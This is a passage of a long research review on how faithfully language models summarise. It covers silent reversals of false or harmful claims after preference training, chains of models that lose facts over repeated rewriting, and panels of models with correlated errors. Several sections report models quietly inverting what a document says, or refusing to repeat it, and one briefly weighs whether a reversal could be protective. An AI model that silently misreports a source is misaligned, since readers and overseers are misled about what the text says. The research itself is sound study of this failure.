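| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and the last stage did little to reduce it. For safety claims that the model rejects, the share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

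The model mostly reversed claims that it had previously reported. Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made such changes visible, but their figures for this model don't fit that account. Hedging rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, and the SFT version hadn't added disclaimers in the first place.

They also propose a cause. If the training pairs mark a faithful summary of a harmful document as the worse answer, the model will learn to avoid such summaries, and may also avoid faithful summaries of other false documents. This is plausible, but they don't show how many such pairs the training data contains.

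A controlled training experiment only partly supports the idea. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Tulu-3 data, then trained it again without the examples that another model had labelled as safety-related. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. After DPO, the model trained without the safety examples scored 48.4 on safety tests, compared with 80.1 for the model trained with them, so the filter clearly removed a lot of the safety training.

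The gap on safety topics fell much less, from 40.4 points to 32.9. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these topics, but more than four fifths of the gap remained without that training. On facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 points to 25.0. DPO added 12.1 points to the overall gap with the safety examples and 11.5 without them, so most of DPO's effect must come from something else in the data or the method.

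The preference for true statements may partly explain this. The researchers gave the Tulu-3 reward model, a program trained to predict which answers raters would prefer, a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, but in only 23.1% of pairs on false statements of fact, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. A model trained on such preferences could learn to correct false documents whether or not they are dangerous.

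This test isn't conclusive either. The researchers wrote the responses from templates to keep their length and fluency equal. When they used real summaries instead, the reward model slightly favoured the unfaithful ones on safety topics, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

They also tried to fix the problem by rerunning DPO on Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs that marked the faithful summary as the better answer. The resulting gap was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points with ordinary DPO. But the SFT model that both versions started from had a gap of only 6.3 points in the same test, so the new pairs avoided much of the damage from ordinary DPO without making the model more faithful than it was before DPO. The researchers didn't measure whether the retrained model was still as safe or capable.

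### Reasoning before summarising

With FaithConflict, asking a model to think through what a document claims usually made its summary less faithful. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for written reasoning before the summary, the gap grew in 17 of the 22 versions. For Llama 3.1 70B, it grew from 26.1 points to 40.7.

Claude became much less faithful to both kinds of document. Its faithfulness rate fell from 66.7% to 10.3% for rejected claims and from 99.0% to 42.4% for accepted ones. Because both rates fell by almost the same amount, the gap between them barely changed, from 32.3 points to 32.1.

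Claude often argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, and its summaries often described the text as fictional, satirical or fabricated. That may be partly a reaction to the test, since the documents really are fabricated. In one summary, Claude pointed out that the supposed study provided "no specific data", as a suspicious reader might have done.

The reasoning made some failures easier to spot. On rejected safety claims, silent reversals fell from 46.9% to 22.3% for the DPO-trained Tulu-3 70B, and from 14.5% to 6.2% for GPT-4o. But a reader can't rely on the reasoning to reveal a reversal. When GPT-4o summarised a document asserting that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, it listed details of the study in its reasoning and then stated that the results showed no evidence for the claim, as if the document had said so.

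Results on real texts were quite different. The researchers had seven models summarise 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Without reasoning, the models were unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts. With reasoning, all seven did better, and the average share of unfaithful summaries fell from 40.9% to 30.5%. Gemma-3 12B improved the most, from 43.0% to 16.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced the newer version in this test, hardly improved.

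Silent reversals almost disappeared too, with two in 4,592 responses, so the high rates on FaithConflict shouldn't be taken as rates for everyday use. The posts averaged 38 words and asserted their claims less firmly than the artificial reports, which may explain why models mostly softened the claims. The test had no matching posts with true claims, so some of the apparent softening may just be how these models describe any Reddit post. It also included no fraudulent journal articles, which would resemble the artificial reports more closely than Reddit posts do.

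Other research suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on how the model reasons. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compares three models that reason internally (o1, o3 and GPT-5) with GPT-4.1 prompted to reason in eight different ways. It uses 100 texts from each of eight collections, including news, dialogues and scientific papers, and does not focus specifically on false claims.

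AlignScore and SummaC both measure how well the source supports a summary. When the prompt included two example summaries, GPT-5 scored highest on both. It averaged 70.0 on AlignScore, while GPT-4.1 averaged 57.6 with a plain prompt and 60.9 with a step-by-step prompt. On SummaC, however, GPT-4.1 scored lower with the step-by-step prompt (33.0) than with the plain one (35.3). The results without examples can't resolve this disagreement between the measures, because the published row for the step-by-step prompt repeats the figures from the test with examples.

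GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in more than its reasoning, so its lead doesn't show that reasoning helped. A better test is to change how much one model reasons. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting, both faithfulness scores fell on the three collections they tried. They suggest that the model was overthinking the source. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. On scientific papers, its largest reasoning budget gave the best SummaC score but the worst AlignScore.

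Reasoning makes summaries of ordinary conversations only slightly less faithful. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, from customer service calls to film scripts. The source supported 95.3% of the facts in Qwen3-235B's summaries without reasoning and 93.9% with it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, covered 71.7% of the key facts, against 60.1% for DeepSeek-V3, and was only half a point less faithful. For most conversations, the extra coverage seems worth that small loss. Faithfulness fell much more on FaithConflict, where the model had a reason to dispute the source.

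### Telling the model only to report

Zahraei and colleagues tried to keep the models' own views out of summaries by instructing 15 of the versions to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. With this instruction, GPT-4o's rate of faithful summaries of claims it rejects rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 83.2% to 97.0%.

Claude improved less, from 66.7% to 75.5%. It largely stopped correcting mathematics, where its rate rose from 64.3% to 91.3%, but it still reported only 39.7% of the prejudiced claims.

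The instruction backfired with some models, as did the accuracy prompt that made summaries of research more sweeping. Gemma-3 12B's rate fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Without the instruction, it often reported a prejudiced claim and added a disclaimer, but the instruction ruled out disclaimers as well as corrections. On documents with prejudiced claims, its disclaimers disappeared and its rate fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Asking for a faithful summary first and any objection in a separate note might work better, though the researchers didn't test this.

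Even the models that improved sometimes failed to follow the instruction to report only what the document said. Given this instruction and a document asserting that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence "refuting" the claim.

Asking for the conclusion in the document's own words affected models very differently. Llama 3.1 70B's gap was only 2.5 points, down from 26.1 for a summary, while Claude's rose to 45.4, the largest in the study. Copying leaves a model less room to soften a claim, but the model can still refuse to repeat it.

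People who run an open model themselves can also try adjusting its internal activity to get more faithful summaries. In Gemma-3 27B, the researchers found a pattern of activity that differed between the two documents in a pair. Strengthening one side of that pattern while the model wrote raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% in a test of 100. The effect collapsed when they strengthened it too much, and nobody has shown what else this adjustment changes.

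### Whether a model should repeat a falsehood

Some of these failures could be defended as good behaviour. If a leaflet says that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs, a summary that repeats the advice could lead a parent to put a child at risk, while one that quietly changes "stomachs" to "backs" might prevent a death.

The same change would mislead a health official checking leaflets for dangerous advice, who would conclude from the summary that the leaflet was sound and let it circulate. The model usually has no information about which of the two readers asked for the summary.

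Zahraei and colleagues reply that a request to summarise a document differs from a request for advice. They argue only that a model that summarises a document shouldn't secretly rewrite it, not that it should pass on harmful instructions. A summary can include the leaflet's recommendation of stomach sleeping and add that this contradicts medical advice, so that the official learns what the leaflet recommends and the parent is warned.

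This is a convincing answer to the case for silent reversals, but a less convincing argument against refusals, which don't deceive anyone. Refusing to repeat a racist claim may be unhelpful to a moderator, but that is a different fault from misreporting it.

Adding the warning also doesn't improve a model's score on this measure. A model that repeated every dangerous falsehood without comment would have a gap of zero, the best possible result. The SFT version of OLMo-3 7B came fairly close, with a gap of 5.0 points. It reported 93.8% of the rejected safety claims as written and didn't attach a disclaimer to any of them. Gemma-3 27B had a larger gap, 13.5 points, but would have been the safer choice for the parent.

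## When one model reworks another model's text

If a model's summary reverses a leaflet's advice on how babies should sleep, a second model that works faithfully from the summary will pass on the reversed advice. Chains like this are becoming common, with one program condensing a report, another turning the summary into a briefing and a third putting the briefing into an email. The final text can differ greatly from the original even when each model stays close to the text it received.

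### What a constant loss would do

Suppose each step keeps 95% of the claims that are still in the text. The share left after $n$ steps is:

$$\text{share left}=0.95^{\,n}$$

If each step keeps 95% of the claims in the one before it, 60% remain after ten steps, 36% after twenty and less than 1% after a hundred. The night bus report would have six of its ten claims left after ten steps, but someone who compared each step only with the previous one would find 95% coverage every time.

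Real chains can depart from this formula in two ways. First, some claims are more likely to survive than others. If five of the bus report's claims always survive and each of the other five has a 90% chance of surviving each step, the first step still keeps 95% of the claims on average. But after fifty steps about five claims remain, where the formula predicts fewer than one. Second, a single step can lose many claims at once. A step that leaves the text intact 95% of the time and ruins it 5% of the time has the same average, but after ten steps about 60% of the texts would be intact and 40% worthless.

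### A news story relayed a hundred times

The closest test of repeated summarising is Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026). They wrote a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, gave it to Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the first copy's message with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 such chains and tracked 26 details.

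About nine details were left after 20 steps, and 8.8 after 100. Keeping 95% of the details at each step would have left 9.3 after 20 steps, close to the actual number, but almost none after 100. Once the text had shrunk to about 50 words, there was little more to cut.

The city's name survived in every chain, and the cost of the work usually did. Dates survived 35% of the time and the council's 6–3 vote 30%. Quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared fastest, with half of them gone within one to three steps. This early loss matters more than the plateau because many real documents could pass through three summaries, but few pass through 100.

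Rewriting can make a text sound less certain as well as more certain. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. After rewriting, the gap between the most and least confident versions had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness. The tentative versions became firmer and the overconfident ones more cautious. In the single rewrites that Belem and colleagues studied, Gemini raised certainty more often than it lowered it, so the starting text may partly determine whether a model raises or lowers certainty.

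Emphasis also changed. One text gave four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes. Models kept 34% of the environmental argument's key ideas when it was passed on alone, but only 14% when the text included the other three. Across this text and a similar one about a campus speaker, models kept 25% of the key ideas in arguments classed as persuasive and 14% in weaker ones, with no difference between arguments for and against. The scoring counted only particular phrases or close variants, so some of the apparent loss may be rewording.

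Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed original and relayed texts to about 200 people per experiment. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Almost none of the second group could say how many jobs the project would create or which councillor had opposed it, though they noticed that the story told them less. However, readers found the relayed versions of the sweetener paragraphs more credible than the originals, whether the original was tentative or overconfident. The gain in trust is arguably not worth having when the original was overconfident, because the relayed text still made a case that the original had supported only with bluster.

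Changing the instruction once could alter a text more than repeating the same instruction a hundred times. A social media post full of anxiety about a new job was still recognisably anxious in 96% of chains after 100 steps. When Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked for a version for a human reader, the figure fell to 27% in a single step, and most of the posts became hopeful.

These results all come from one model, with one or a few texts per experiment. That model wrote the text at every step, so the results can't show what happens when different models take turns.

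### Long editing jobs

Current models also lose content when they are supposed to keep all of it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music notation. Each test paired an edit with its reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so differences from it count as damage unless they are harmless. The researchers wrote a scoring program for each field that ignores harmless changes, such as 0.2 kg for 200 g.

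The table gives average scores out of 100. The third column is calculated from the second, assuming that every pair of edits does the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits, at a constant rate | After 20 edits, measured | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 50% |
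| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 0 | 14.7 | 96% |

Every model in the table did better than a constant rate predicts, probably because some documents are much easier to damage than others. Most of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, for example. A model's score after the first pair of edits is also a poor guide to its final score. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after the first pair but finished 16 points apart.

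Roughly 80% or more of the total damage came from large failures, meaning losses of at least 10 points in one pair of edits, although the averages suggest steady erosion. Many of Gemini's documents therefore stayed nearly intact, while others lost a great deal at once. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder for a reader to spot.

Unlike the library story, these documents didn't settle. After 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score had fallen below 60 and it was still losing content, though more slowly. Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on those of about 10,000.

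Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the test as a deliberate stress test with little human checking between steps. It said commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying each step, but gave no figures. The tests involved editing, and each chain used a single model. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so these scores can't be used as estimates for repeated summaries.

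### Why texts settle

Researchers have noticed that repeated rewriting pulls texts towards typical levels of properties such as length and positivity. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. The models were told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Programs measured each version's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or abusive it was).

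To find out where the chains were heading, the researchers fitted a straight line:

$$\text{final value}=I+s\times\text{initial value}$$

If $s$ is 0, every chain ends at the same level wherever it began. If $s$ is 1, the differences between the starting texts persist in full. If $s$ is between 0 and 1, a chain that starts at $I/(1-s)$ ends at the same level, which the researchers call an attractor. For example, if $I$ is 600 characters and $s$ is 0.2, a text of 500 characters would end at 700 and one of 1,500 at 900, both closer to the attractor at 750.

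The pull towards the attractor was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger with open-ended instructions than with tight ones. Additional training could move the attractor and change its strength, so different models can draw the same text towards different levels of a property such as toxicity. The distribution after many steps often differed significantly from that after one, so testing a single rewrite can miss the effect. None of the three tasks was summarising, though rephrasing is fairly close to it.

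Wording can also settle into a repeating pattern. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The text soon alternated between two versions, with each paraphrase resembling the one two steps earlier. The cycle persisted when four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) took turns. The researchers found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translation. Summarising isn't reversible, because the omitted facts are gone, so a chain of summaries may stop changing simply because the text has become too short to cut.

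### Whether mixing models makes it worse

The best-known test of mixed chains uses translation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the languages were French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai.

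The library story had mostly lost facts, but a BBC story about a lorry driver acquired false ones. In the original, the driver was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, Llama's version described a bus being fined $50,000. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, which was followed by an explosion.

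Mohamed and colleagues scored factual loss with FActScore, a measure of faithfulness that ignores omissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each claim against the original. The table shows the average slope of the score for the news stories, and a more negative slope means faster loss. In the last column, the model was chosen at random for each translation.

| Language | Llama alone | Mistral alone | Llama and Mistral mixed |
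|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 | −0.035 |

The slopes are useful only for ranking the chains. They can't be average losses per round trip across all 100, because losing 0.035 each time would add up to more than the entire score. The published standard errors are also about half as large as the slopes.

Mohamed and colleagues write that the mixed chain did slightly worse in French than either model alone, but its score matches Mistral's to three decimal places. In Thai, it did a little better than Mistral and much worse than Llama. The mixed chain therefore performed at roughly the level of its weaker model, plausibly because Llama can't repair a fact that Mistral has already garbled. These results suggest that adding a weak model to a strong one makes the output worse, but they aren't evidence that changing models is harmful in itself.

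In further tests, putting French and Thai in the same round trip gave the two models a slope of −0.036, almost the same as with Thai alone. Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, improved the slope slightly to −0.034, while adding Chinese and German instead worsened it to −0.038. After ten round trips, the original text supported only 5% to 8% of the claims in these three chains, and after 100 it supported 4% in each.

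Based on these figures, the choice of language matters far more than the number of models. Adding Chinese and German had a small effect, but this may be due to the extra steps rather than the variety of languages, because each round trip then took five translations instead of three, which gave more chances for error.

A smaller experiment does suggest that mixing models causes harm. Mohamed and colleagues had the models rephrase 30 news stories in English, which rules out language as an explanation. Llama and Mistral together lost more than either alone, and all three models together lost the most, in both wording and facts. This contradicts the translation result, where Gemma had helped. It is compatible with the findings of Wang and colleagues, because they compared each paraphrase with its recent predecessors instead of the original, and a chain can settle into a stable form that is far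 from the original.

So mixing models may do harm when they rephrase a text, but the evidence comes from 30 stories and three small models from 2023 and 2024. No published study appears to have tested repeated summarising by a mixture of current models. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) notes that most work on chains uses translation or social content, where a program can't easily check the facts. It also cites a study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy collapsed within five stages of delegated work, so short chains aren't necessarily safe.

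### Slowing the loss

Mohamed and colleagues tested two remedies, a lower temperature and stricter prompts, each on 30 news stories and only with Llama. When the model repeatedly translated stories into French and back at a temperature close to zero, the score dropped slightly over the first two round trips and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. With almost no randomness, a text that comes back from French unchanged will keep coming back unchanged. Stricter prompts also preserved more of the facts than a bare request to translate. Neither remedy prevented all loss, and neither has had a comparable test on summaries.

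Changing what each step receives attacks the problem more directly. *ConCise* (2026), a method for answering questions that take several rounds of searching, starts from a result in information theory. If $Z$ stands for the facts in the source and $S_1, S_2, S_3$ for successive summaries, each made only from the one before, then:

$$I(Z;S_1)\ge I(Z;S_2)\ge I(Z;S_3)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much a text reveals about the facts. It can't rise from one rewrite to the next. A later model might guess a missing figure correctly, but nothing in its source would support the guess.

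The inequality doesn't specify how quickly information is lost, and it stops applying once a later step has access to the original. *ConCise* avoids repeated compression by adding a short note after each round and never rewriting the earlier notes. The first compression can still leave something out, and the set of notes grows with every round.

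## Comparing and combining summaries from several models

When each model summarises the previous model's summary, a fact that one model drops is lost to every model after it. If several models summarise the original separately instead, another summary may still include the fact. A reader can also see where the summaries disagree and check those claims in the source. Both benefits depend on the models making different mistakes.

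### Voting and pooling

Suppose three models each summarise the night bus report. Passenger numbers averaged 140 a night but fell in the last two months, which is an important qualifier to the average. Each model has a 0.4 chance of mentioning the fall and a 0.05 chance of adding the false claim that the council plans to end the service.

A majority vote keeps the claims that at least two summaries contain, while a union keeps every claim that appears in any of them. If the models decide independently and each includes a claim with probability $p$, the claim's chances of surviving are:

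$$\text{majority}=3p^2(1-p)+p^3\qquad\text{union}=1-(1-p)^3$$

For the qualifier, the majority formula gives 0.288 + 0.064, or about 35%. The table also shows the results if all three models share one decision half the time and decide independently the other half.

| Claim | One model | Majority vote | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| True qualifier, independent decisions | 40% | 35% | 78% |
| True qualifier, partly shared decisions | 40% | 38% | 59% |
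| False claim, independent decisions | 5% | 0.7% | 14% |
| False claim, partly shared decisions | 5% | 2.9% | 10% |

When models are independent, voting removes most of the false claims that individual models invent, but it also removes true details that only a minority of models keep. Combining all the claims from every summary keeps most of those details, but the result has nearly three times as many false claims as a single model's summary. When models make the same choices, both methods give results closer to a single model's, so they achieve less.

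A reader who only compares the summaries has the same problem. If the models are independent and one summary contains the invented council plan, at least one of the other two will almost certainly omit it. If the models' decisions are partly shared, all three summaries will contain the plan in about half of such cases, and the reader will see no disagreement.

Disagreement between summaries doesn't prove an error either. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reasons that if two models' answers differ significantly, at least one of the models is probably hallucinating. That makes sense for a question with one right answer, but a summary may leave out a claim because it had no room. In the independent example, the three summaries disagree about the true qualifier 72% of the time and about the false claim only 14% of the time. So when only one summary includes a claim, that is a reason to check the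 source, not to delete the claim.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) argues for consulting other models because running one model several times won't expose an error it makes every time. But other models may make the same error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

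Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a wrong option that misleads one model may mislead them all. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes as a sign of the group's knowledge. However, if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

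Researchers often express shared errors as an effective number of independent judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the number is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Nine judges count as nine if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. The table gives results from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026); *SynthAVE* (2026), in which models check product labels for online shops; and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

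| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's task is the closest to checking a summary. The models decided whether one short text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These comparisons slightly favour the best member, because nobody knows in advance which model that will be. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost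 never all agree on a wrong answer.

People disagreed a lot about a third of Kohli's items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. This can't fully explain the result, because human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure of independence.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the three leading models judged which of two responses was better. On one benchmark they were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Because there were so few errors, a few wrong labels in the benchmark could account for much of this, since three good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. On a second benchmark, about safety, the models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was below their average of 71%.

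Adding less similar judges doesn't necessarily help, because the judges also need to be accurate. The small open models shared few errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07), and a mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8. The panel's majority vote beat the three leading models on the safety benchmark (71.3% against 68.0%) but did worse on the other benchmark (91.5% against 93.3%), where the small models were much less accurate.

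None of these studies measured shared errors in summaries. A summariser isn't limited to four options, so two models are less likely to invent the same thing by chance. In Liu and colleagues' study, five models wrote abstracts of the same paper and made eight errors between them, all different. Slips such as a wrong name or number may therefore mostly differ between models, though the evidence is from summaries of only one paper. Models can still share broad tendencies. Many of those that Peters and Chin-Yee tested turned findings about particular patients into general claims, and a vote among such models would keep the general version.

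### Different words, same errors

Programs can often identify which model wrote a text, but this doesn't show that the models make different mistakes. One summary might describe the cost of the night bus trial as "half its budget" and another as "50% under budget", which is the same wrong figure in different words.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses embeddings to compare how similar the models' responses are, and a separate score for shared errors:

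$$\text{shared-error score}=\frac{\text{pairs of answers with the same wrong answer}}{\text{pairs with at least one wrong answer}}$$

Suppose two models answer a question five times each, which gives 25 pairs with one answer from each model. One model gives a particular wrong answer four times and the other gives it three times. They share the error in 12 pairs and are both right in two. Leaving out those two pairs, the score is 12/23, or 0.52. Rephrasing the answers wouldn't change the score.

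A checking system and a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true both need models that make different errors. A reader who wants to know what a summary left out needs models that omit different things. Varied wording doesn't help a checking system, and may hinder one that relies on similarity scores, which are strongly affected by style. It can make a difficult passage easier for a reader to follow, but three summaries in different styles may also look like independent confirmation when they aren't.

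The practical way to choose models for a panel is to check a sample of their summaries against the sources by hand and count how often two models make the same mistake. Choosing models from different companies is a weaker safeguard against shared mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and still 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in correlation between pairs of leading models from the same provider (0.40) and pairs from different providers (0.42).

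### Choosing one summary from several

An early attempt to use several models together was *Multi-LLM Text Summarization* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It describes two procedures:

- In the centralised version, each model writes a summary of about 160 words and one model picks the best, with a confidence score from 0 to 10. If the score is too low, the models see the previous summaries and try again.
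- In the decentralised version, every model votes for a summary. If none wins a majority, the models try again, and after the last round a summary from a model chosen in advance wins.

Neither procedure merges the final summaries. If the winning summary omits the qualifier, it stays out even if the losing summary had it.

On scientific papers and US government reports, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini together scored up to three times as high as single models on ROUGE and BLEU, which also counts shared words. The average gain was 73% for the centralised version and 70% for the decentralised one. Adding GPT-4o as a third model didn't improve the results, and neither did extra rounds.

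Much of the multi-model versions' gain may come from their shorter summaries. The documents were too long for the system to process whole, so it split them into sections of 4,000 characters. The single-model baselines joined their section summaries end to end, which for an average paper would make well over 1,000 words. The human-written abstracts averaged 164 words. The multi-model versions summarised the joined summaries again, which brought them much closer to the length of the abstracts. A fair comparison would give a single model the same second pass.

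Shared words are also a poor guide to faithfulness. Seven people rated ten pairs of the summaries, but only for coherence, conciseness and fluency, and without seeing the sources. The study therefore doesn't show that using two models made the summaries more accurate.

### Finding and correcting errors together

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-REFINE*, tested faithfulness directly and compared mixed models with copies of one model. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to correct existing summaries of broadcast interviews (MediaSum), council meetings (MeetingBank) and chatbot conversations (UltraChat). The work has three steps:

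1. A model marks each sentence of the summary as supported by the source or not.
2. It criticises each unsupported sentence by pointing out the error and suggesting a correction.
3. It rewrites the summary using the criticisms.

At each step, two models can read each other's answers and reply, for up to ten rounds. For criticisms and rewrites, they can either revise their own texts or choose the best candidate, which the researchers call reranking. The table shows each arrangement's scores. The error-finding score is the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones. The criticism score is how often the criticism identified the error that a person had found. The rewriting score comes from MiniCheck, an entailment model.

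| Task | GPT-4o | Claude | Better pair of copies | GPT-4o with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors, interviews | 72.1 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Finding errors, meetings | 76.5 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Choosing the one faithful summary of three, interviews | 73.1 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| Choosing the one faithful summary of three, meetings | 62.5 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Criticising, by choosing between candidates | 67.1 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
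| Rewriting, by choosing between candidates | 84.6 | 82.8 | 84.9 | 83.4 |

Combining different models helped most with finding errors, where adding a second copy of the same model didn't help. But the leads over Claude alone were only 1.6 and 2.5 points, on about 325 sentences each, and could be chance. For choosing among three summaries, two copies of Claude did as well as the mixed pair. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only a few dozen test cases, so a lead of a few points may reflect just one or two summaries. With five candidate summaries from the interviews, the mixed pair scored 45.5, lower than either model alone.

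Copies of one model gave the best results for criticism and rewriting. When two agents revised their own rewrites after reading each other's, the MiniCheck score fell to 79.1 for two Claudes and 81.4 for the mixed pair, below what either model achieved alone. Two GPT-4os did slightly better by revising than by choosing, but the difference was not significant.

Discussion also helped little with the hard cases. The agents had a balanced accuracy of 76.2% on the 751 sentences they agreed about immediately. On the 50 they agreed about after one round of discussion, their balanced accuracy was 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Their disagreement did help identify difficult sentences, but a person would have had to judge them.

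Wan and colleagues combined the best arrangement for each step. GPT-4o and Claude look for errors together, two instances of Claude criticise, and two instances of GPT-4o rewrite. The next table shows the MiniCheck scores for the complete process.

| Arrangement | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| One GPT-4o for every step | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
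| One Claude finds and criticises errors, one GPT-4o rewrites | 78.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 |
| Two GPT-4os for every step | 79.9 | 87.0 | 79.9 |
| Combined method without the error-finding step | 81.7 | 86.7 | 80.8 |
| Combined method | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

The combined method scored highest on all three collections. But a single GPT-4o working through the same steps achieved 60% of the improvement on MediaSum, 85% on MeetingBank and 74% on UltraChat, so most of the improvement came from checking and correcting the summary rather than from using several models. The combined method beat the best of the three simpler three-step arrangements by 2.5, 0.4 and 0.2 points respectively, and the paper doesn't mark any of these leads as statistically significant.

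Using two GPT-4os is a reasonable control for extra computation, and on MediaSum this did much worse than the combined method. That could be because different models catch different errors, or just because Claude is a better critic. A version with two Claudes at every step would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The error-finding step, the only one in which different models discussed the same question, added 0.7 points on each collection.

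The scores don't account for omissions, so a rewrite that deletes a doubtful sentence can score higher than one that corrects it, even though the prompt's instruction was to make as few changes as possible. Both models date from 2024.

Wan and colleagues also paired GPT-4o with a small Llama model. When the two disagreed, Llama usually switched to GPT-4o's answer, but in 18% of cases GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer from Llama. The pair was slightly worse at finding errors than GPT-4o alone (71.1 against 72.1).

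### More models or more attempts

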